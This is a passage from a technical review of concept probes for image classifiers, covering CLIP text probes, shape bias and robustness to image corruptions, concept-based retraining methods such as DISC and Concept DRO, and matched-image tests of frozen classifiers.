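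The researchers then compared text probes with linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors, using two AUC scores. Spurious AUC measures how well a probe separates true images of the class from misleading ones, and valid AUC measures how well it separates the true images from images of other ImageNet classes. Text probes did better only on spurious visual cues. Linear classifiers did much better on ambiguous names and text inside images.

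The choice of test images may exaggerate both differences. The experimenters found the ambiguous cases by looking for mistakes made by a text probe, which puts text probes at a disadvantage. The spurious cases include 50 cues known from earlier work on ImageNet, which may favour text probes over classifiers trained on that dataset.

Rewording the phrase is a practical check. The next table shows how much spurious AUC changed when the experimenters described the class more fully, put its name into templates such as "an image of a …", or did both.

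| Kind of failure | Templates | Fuller description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text inside the image | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Better wording helped with ambiguity but made no difference to spurious cues. If CLIP associates fire engines with firemen, a longer description of a fire engine is unlikely to remove the association.

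Editing the images can confirm that a suspected cue changes a classifier's answers. In a classifier built on a medical version of CLIP, one component that strongly favoured "not melanoma" responded to a red tint. When the experimenters made the test images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

### Cues without a word

A word list can also leave out concepts that CLIP's components respond to. When researchers compared the components with the class names in ImageNet-21k, a much larger list than the usual 1,000, many strongly active components matched no name well. Some responded to clip art, video-game graphics, watermarks or car logos. People can name these things after seeing the pictures, so a longer list would solve the problem there. It would help less with the many components whose most strongly activating images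 had little in common.

A word list may also miss position as a cue. In maps of the contributions $\phi_{hw}$, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that many "building" probes responded to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Their other probe visualisations did not clearly show this. Position-independent probes were much less likely to respond to the corner.

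The images that activate a direction most don't always reveal such a cue. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network on squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position indicated the shape, with squares on the left. The six images with the highest logit for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. Of six images with a logit near zero, three showed other shapes on the left. The example is small, but it suggests that users should also look at images in the middle of the range, where a weak cue can make a visible difference.

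Most of the planted biases described so far, such as medical devices and coloured digits, have obvious names. Planting a cue that is hard to name, such as a gradual change in brightness, would test whether a text-based search misses it.

### Comparing image and text probes

Probes built from example photographs and probes built from words tend to make different errors, so a user could build one of each and check whether they rank the same test images in the same order. A "striped" CAV made from wildlife photographs might respond to grass and rank a lawn above a striped shirt, while a probe built from the word "striped" probably wouldn't. A probe trained on photographs of cranes, the birds, should score pictures of building sites differently from one built from the word "crane".

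No published study seems to have tested this proposed check or worked out how much disagreement should count as a warning. Agreement between the two probes would be weak evidence if CLIP had learned from similar photographs, because both could then associate stripes with grass. Testing them on pictures of striped shirts and plain lawns would still reveal the error.

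## From a probe result to accuracy under covariate shift

A reliable probe shows what a classifier responds to, but developers usually want to know how accurate the classifier will be on images unlike its training images. Researchers have looked for a link between probe results and this accuracy mainly by studying shape bias. Noise, fog and poor contrast change the pixels of a photograph but not what it shows, so they are covariate shifts as long as the object remains recognisable. They also seem likely to disturb texture more than outline, in which case networks with a high shape bias should classify the altered images more accurately.

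### Shape bias and distorted images

Geirhos and colleagues tested this prediction on their ResNet-50 trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs given the textures of random paintings. They added noise to the test images, lowered the contrast, filtered out coarse or fine detail, and warped the images locally. The network was a few points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on undistorted images but more accurate under almost every distortion. It often did about as well as people, even though it had seen none of the distortions in training. Blur was the exception, reducing its accuracy more than the ordinary network's.

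Results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, are less favourable to the prediction. The table gives error scores (lower is better) for four versions of ResNet-50.

| Training images | Average of 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Low contrast | Defocus blur | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.7 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 76.8 |
| Stylized images | 77.3 | 71.2 | 63.6 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
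| Both | 69.3 | 66.2 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Both, then photographs again | 73.8 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 73.2 |

The network trained only on stylized images has a shape bias of 81%, but its average error is slightly higher than that of the ordinary network. It is more accurate than the ordinary network on noisy and low-contrast images but much less accurate on blurred and compressed ones. Training on both stylized and ordinary images gave the lowest average error and improved on ordinary training for 13 of the 15 corruptions. In the REFINED-BIAS study, a ResNet-50 trained on both had a shape bias of only 37%.

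Object detection shows the same pattern. When Geirhos and colleagues used the networks as encoders in an object detector, it scored 70.7 with an encoder trained on photographs, 70.6 with one trained on stylized images and 74.0 with one trained on both. They attribute the benefits to a shape-based representation. The figures fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that training on varied surfaces makes a network robust to changes of surface and raises shape bias as a side effect.

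### A training schedule modelled on infant sight

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, raised shape bias by imitating how human sight matures. They first trained networks on images as a newborn might see them, then gradually improved the images to match the sight of a 25-year-old. In one version, each pass through the training data represented two months of life. All tests used normal-quality images, apart from any distortion being studied.

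The schedule changes three properties of an image. Blur imitates an infant's poor sharpness of vision. Colour starts near grey and grows stronger with age $t$:

$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\, I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\, I_{\text{colour}},$$

where $S_t$ rises from 0 to 1 according to measurements of people. To imitate weak contrast vision, the team splits each image into wave patterns of different widths and deletes those weaker than a threshold,

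$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\, \beta\, (1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}.$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls. Early in training, only the strongest patterns pass the threshold, and these mostly carry the large forms in a picture.

On ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version of the schedule that favoured accuracy raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and a version that favoured shape reached 90%. Lu and colleagues chose these versions partly for their shape bias in a search on a smaller dataset, so the distortion tests are more independent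 evidence than the shape-bias scores.

Those tests compared the balanced version with ordinary training on 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. At high strengths, the balanced version was about twice as accurate under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under defects such as compression and missing pixels. It also resisted adversarial attacks better, with 39% accuracy under the strongest version of one common attack, compared with 11% for ordinary training.

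Higher shape bias and greater robustness therefore went together in this study, but a comparison with the stylized network shows that the score alone predicts little. The two networks have almost the same shape bias, 83% and 81%, but blur hurts the stylized network more than an ordinary one and hurts the other network less. Their training explains this difference better than their shape bias does, since the stylized network was trained on paintings full of sharp edges and the other on blurred images.

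Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the three changes. Weak contrast vision alone gave a shape bias of 73%, while blur alone gave 41%. Weak contrast vision also contributed most to robustness, while the blur and colour changes helped mainly with blurred or compressed images. These results are consistent with shape bias causing robustness, but the two could also share a cause. A network that doesn't see weak wave patterns early in training has little chance to rely on them, and noise may disturb these patterns most.

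A test with hidden shapes gives another reason not to rely on one score. It uses 6,874 pictures of scenes whose layout forms one of 16 abstract shapes. The ImageNet-trained version that favoured shape identified the hidden shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. The latter's activations still grouped the pictures mainly by scene.

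### Comparing two datasets by concept

Concept probes can also show how new images differ from the training images. Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes on which networks trained on ImageNet do poorly. They mapped a ResNet-50's activations into CLIP's space and computed each image's similarity to "indoors". The similarities were higher for ObjectNet than for ImageNet.

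To check that the difference wasn't due to chance, they used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F(s)$ is the share of a dataset's images with a similarity of at most $s$, the test measures the largest gap between the two datasets' shares:

$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) - F_{\text{ObjectNet}}(s) \right|.$$

For example, if 80% of the images in one dataset and 50% in the other have a similarity below some value, $D$ is at least 0.3. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that developers keep a bank of concepts, compute the similarities for incoming images and flag any concept whose similarities shift significantly. With large datasets, however, even a tiny shift is statistically significant, so the size of $D$ is more useful than the test result.

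A large shift in "indoors" still doesn't show that being indoors causes the errors. Suppose that a shift moves every activation in the last layer by a distance $\delta$ along the concept direction $v$. The lead of the correct class $k$ over a rival $j$, which is the difference between their logits, then changes by

$$\delta\,(w_k - w_j) \cdot v.$$

If $(w_k - w_j) \cdot v$ is −0.5 and $\delta$ is 2, every lead shrinks by 1. Accuracy falls by ten points if a tenth of the images had leads between 0 and 1, and doesn't fall if every lead was above 1. If the classifier ignores the concept, the product is 0 and even a large shift along $v$ leaves the leads unchanged. Predicting accuracy therefore requires the size of the shift, the classifier's sensitivity to the concept and the spread of its leads, but comparing the datasets gives only the size of the shift. Real shifts also move activations along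 many other directions.

### Counting the concepts a model encodes

A model that encodes many concepts might have more evidence to use when one cue fails. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) examines whether robust models encode more concepts than fragile ones. It measures accuracy on ImageNet and five shifted datasets, including ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

Models that do well on ImageNet usually do better on the shifted datasets too, so the team used effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet score predicts. For an ImageNet accuracy $A$ and an average accuracy $A_{\text{shift}}$ on the other datasets, it is

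$$A_{\text{shift}} - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}, \qquad u = 0.76 \ln\frac{A}{1 - A} - 1.49.$$

The two constants come from a line fitted to many existing models. The line predicts that a model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet will score about 23% on the shifted datasets. OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scores 60% on ImageNet and 44% on the shifted datasets, so its effective robustness is about 21 points.

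The team counted concepts using Broden, a collection of 63,305 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, such as "street", "pink", "metal" and "swirly". They split the weights of each model's final layer into perpendicular directions. For each direction and concept, they took equal numbers of images with and without the concept and ranked them by their position along the direction. Average precision measures how well the ranking puts the concept's images first. For each image with the concept, they calculated the share of images up to and including that one that show the concept, then averaged those shares. If the order is yes, yes, no, yes, no, no, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is 0.92. The team defined a model as encoding a concept if any direction reaches 0.9.

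At first, the number of concepts a model encodes seems to predict its robustness well. CLIP models that classify by class name encoded far more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet labels, and fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered both the number of concepts and the robustness. In one CoCa model, a type related to CLIP, the number of concepts fell from 674 to 530 and effective robustness fell from 24 to 14 points.

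The exceptions are CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with text from the internet. Some of them encode about as many concepts as robust CLIP models, but they have no effective robustness. The next table compares ResNet-50s. Its last column gives the average number of concepts per direction, and effective robustness can be calculated from the accuracies using the formula above.

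| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on shifted datasets | Effective robustness | Concepts per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 60 | 44 | 21 | 3.0 |
| CLIP, CC-12M | 36 | 27 | 14 | 5.3 |
| CLIP, YFCC-15M | 32 | 18 | 7 | 6.4 |
| CLIP, ImageNet with titles | 25 | 9 | 0 | 10.5 |
| CLIP, ImageNet with titles and descriptions | 27 | 9 | −1 | 10.5 |
| CLIP, ImageNet with titles, descriptions and tags | 28 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
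| ImageNet labels | 70 | 30 | 0 | not reported |

The two models with the highest average number of concepts per direction have no effective robustness, and the most robust model has the lowest average. This average differs from the number of different concepts, because several directions can encode the same one, but it predicts robustness no better. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that the number of different concepts depends mainly on the training text. Adding tags to the titles and descriptions left a model with barely more concepts than the network trained on labels.

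The count can also include accidental matches. A random direction ranks five images with a concept above five images without it about once in 252 tries, so a layer with 512 directions would contain about two such matches. Concepts with many example images are much less likely to match a direction by chance.

Encoding textures isn't a sign that a model lacks robustness either. In two of OpenAI's CLIP vision transformers, the most influential direction best matched "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". Fine-tuning made both models less robust, and the most influential direction then best matched "martial arts gym" in one and "tennis court" in the other.

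Of the properties that Crabbé and colleagues measured, only outlier features appeared exclusively in robust models. These are individual numbers in the activation that are far larger than the rest, and many of the robust models had them. Fine-tuned CLIP models kept some of their robustness without outlier features, so the absence of these features is only weak evidence that a model isn't robust. The team suspects that large, varied training data produces both the outliers and the robustness.

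### Training against a discovered concept

Intervening on a cue gives stronger evidence than these comparisons. If a probe has identified a harmful cue, training that breaks the cue's link to the class should raise accuracy on data where that link doesn't hold, and training against a randomly chosen cue should help less. DISC, the method in *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), searches for such cues and trains against them at the same time.

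DISC starts from a bank of 224 concepts in six categories, including textures such as "stripes" and objects such as "bed". It uses 200 pictures of each concept, generated by Stable Diffusion, to compute a CAV $v_i$ for that concept. It then clusters the training images of each class, using the activations and predictions of a network trained in the ordinary way, and combines clusters from different classes into groups called environments.

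In each environment $j$, it computes the gradient $M_j$ of the loss with respect to the final layer's weights. The product $v_i \cdot M_j^{\top}$ gives one number per class, which describes how strongly the images in that environment tie the concept to the class. The concept's sensitivity is the variance of this number across environments, for the class $y$ most associated with the concept:

$$S_i = \operatorname{Var}_j \bigl[ (v_i \cdot M_j^{\top})_y \bigr].$$

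Suppose the values for "bed" and the class "cat" are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in three environments, which gives a variance of about 0.11. A feature that every cat shows, with a value of 0.5 in all three, has a variance of 0. DISC would flag "bed" as a possible shortcut because its link to cats depends on which cats are in the environment.

It then blends pictures of suspected concepts into training images of the other classes, so that dogs appear with beds too:

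$$x' = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda)\, x_{\text{concept}}.$$

The label stays the same, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method remeasures the sensitivities every epoch, since the network may start using a new shortcut once an old one stops working.

Wu and colleagues tested DISC on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs in different surroundings. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

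| Training | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| Extra weight for rare groups | 76.2 | 60.5 |
| Group distributionally robust optimization | 90.6 | 66.0 |
| DISC | 88.7 | 73.5 |

On Waterbirds, DISC also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which requires background labels. That step alone raised accuracy by 12.5 points, so it may account for up to half of DISC's 25-point gain. On MetaShift, DISC used no such labels and still did best. On skin lesions with several spurious cues, it raised the average AUC from 0.36 with ordinary training to 0.55, a large gain but only slightly above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

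DISC also did better than a version that blended in random concepts, which is evidence that the choice of concept matters. The exact name seems to matter less. With "bamboo" and "forest" removed from the concept bank, DISC selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points. So an improvement after training against "canopy" shows that something leafy misled the classifier, but not necessarily a canopy.

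DISC works only if the training data contains exceptions to the spurious correlation. If every cat lies on a bed, the link between the two doesn't vary, and the method can't distinguish the one that defines the class from the one that doesn't. The same problem would arise with the red 5s and green 8s.

### Labelling groups with a concept

Users who already suspect a cue can use a concept probe to label their training data. Yang, Liu and colleagues do this in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, with a method called Concept DRO. They first train a network in the ordinary way, so it probably learns the spurious cue. For Waterbirds, they then generate 50 pictures of bamboo and broadleaf trees and 50 of oceans and lakes, and compute a CAV that separates the two sets.

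The method computes the cosine similarity of each training and validation image to this CAV. A simple statistical model splits the similarities into two clusters, which the method treats as land and water. These estimated backgrounds and the true class labels together define the four groups. A new network trains on these groups with group distributionally robust optimization.

Concept DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice, a method that needs true group labels for the validation images. The difference was 5 points on Waterbirds and 6.5 points on celebrity faces. Concept DRO came close to the accuracy of training with true group labels for every image. Compared with methods that use no group labels, its worst-group accuracy was up to 12.6 points higher on Waterbirds and up to 33.1 points higher on celebrity faces.

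Yang and colleagues knew which backgrounds the dataset contained and named them in the prompts for the image generator. Their results show that a rough concept direction can be good enough to repair a known problem. They are weaker evidence that the probe would have revealed the problem, because the method can work even if the first network encodes the background without using it.

### Removing a concept from the activations

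Another intervention leaves the encoder alone and deletes a concept from its activations. A concept may occupy several directions, which together form a subspace. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the cleaned activation is

$$z' = (I - V V^{\top})\, z.$$

When the subspace is spanned by one direction, this is the same erasure as in the fire engine example. A linear classifier applied to $z'$ can no longer use any information in the subspace.

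The right subspace is hard to find when the spurious cue and the core feature usually occur together. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, give the example of a probe for grassland that learns to detect cows' horns because the two appear in the same pictures. Removing the probe's direction then also removes some of the information about horns.

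Suppose the first number in a layer measures horns and the second measures grass, and the probe for grass has the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A cow on sand has the activation (5, 0). Its position along the probe's direction is 3, so removing that direction subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). If the classifier uses only horns, its cow logit would fall from 5 to 3.2. A user might wrongly take this as evidence that the classifier relies on grass. Vitry and colleagues suspected such an overlap in their coloured digits.

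Holstege and colleagues estimate both directions together by training one linear classifier for the background and another for the animal, with the two weight vectors required to be perpendicular. In the example, this would push the two directions towards (0, 1) and (1, 0). They repeat this step to find further directions and use statistical tests to decide when to stop. They then train a new linear classifier to recognise animals from the cleaned activations.

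The method reportedly separates the class from the spurious cue better than earlier removal methods on Waterbirds and celebrity faces. It needs labels for both, and it assumes that useful directions for the two can be perpendicular, which is less plausible for a cue such as the yellow of a banana.

### Testing one frozen classifier

Retraining and removal both change the classifier, so neither directly measures how the original will do on new images. To measure that, a user can keep the classifier frozen and change the images. For example, if developers suspect that a classifier relies on grass to tell cows from camels, they would first write down their prediction that it will mistake some cows on sand for camels.

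Next, the developers probe for grass. A text probe and a CAV made from images of lawns without animals should rank test images in a similar order. They then compute $(w_{\text{cow}} - w_{\text{camel}}) \cdot v$ at the last layer. A positive value means that more grass raises the "cow" score relative to the "camel" score.

The matched images come from photographs in which the animal is clearly visible, so that its label doesn't depend on the surroundings. The developers cut out 200 cows and paste each one onto new grass and onto sand, at the same size and position and with similar lighting. The version on new grass is the control for damage from editing, like the same-class backgrounds in ImageNet-9.

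Suppose the classifier recognises 190 cows in the original photographs, 184 on new grass and 150 on sand. Editing costs 3 points, and moving from grass to sand costs another 17. To judge the uncertainty, the developers count the cows that the classifier recognises only on grass, say $b = 38$, and only on sand, $c = 4$. With $n = 200$ pairs, the drop and its standard error are

$$\frac{b - c}{n} = 0.17, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.03.$$

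A drop of 17 points with a standard error of 3 is very unlikely to be due to chance. What it means depends partly on the probe:

| Probe result for grass | Accuracy on sand | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Falls | The classifier uses the background, and the drop measures the cost of this change |
| Positive | Stays the same | Grass affects the logits, but other evidence decides these images |
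| None | Falls | The probe's direction is wrong, or another part of the edit matters |
| None | Stays the same | The classifier shows no reliance on grass in images like these |

When accuracy falls, the cause could be the missing grass or the added sand, which may count as evidence for a camel. A third version of the images, with a plain road as the background, would help to separate the two causes. If accuracy on the road is as high as on grass, the sand caused the drop. If the probe is positive but accuracy stays the same, the developers should check whether the score for "cow" has a smaller lead over the other classes. A smaller lead suggests that errors could appear when the animal is further away or partly hidden, which they can test with new matched images.

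The same procedure works for colour, which is easy to change without moving an edge. Texture is harder, because repainting an animal's coat also alters the contours inside its outline. Changing the texture in a second way would show whether the result depends on the editing method.

The matched images also give a rough forecast. If 30% of the cows on a new farm stand on sand and the rest on grass, the expected accuracy for cows is

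$$0.7 \times 92\% + 0.3 \times 75\% \approx 87\%.$$

The forecast assumes that the cows on the new farm otherwise resemble those in the test. If the farm's cameras also work at dusk, the developers need matched images that change only the light, and others that change both the light and the ground, because the accuracy lost when both change may not equal the sum of the separate losses.
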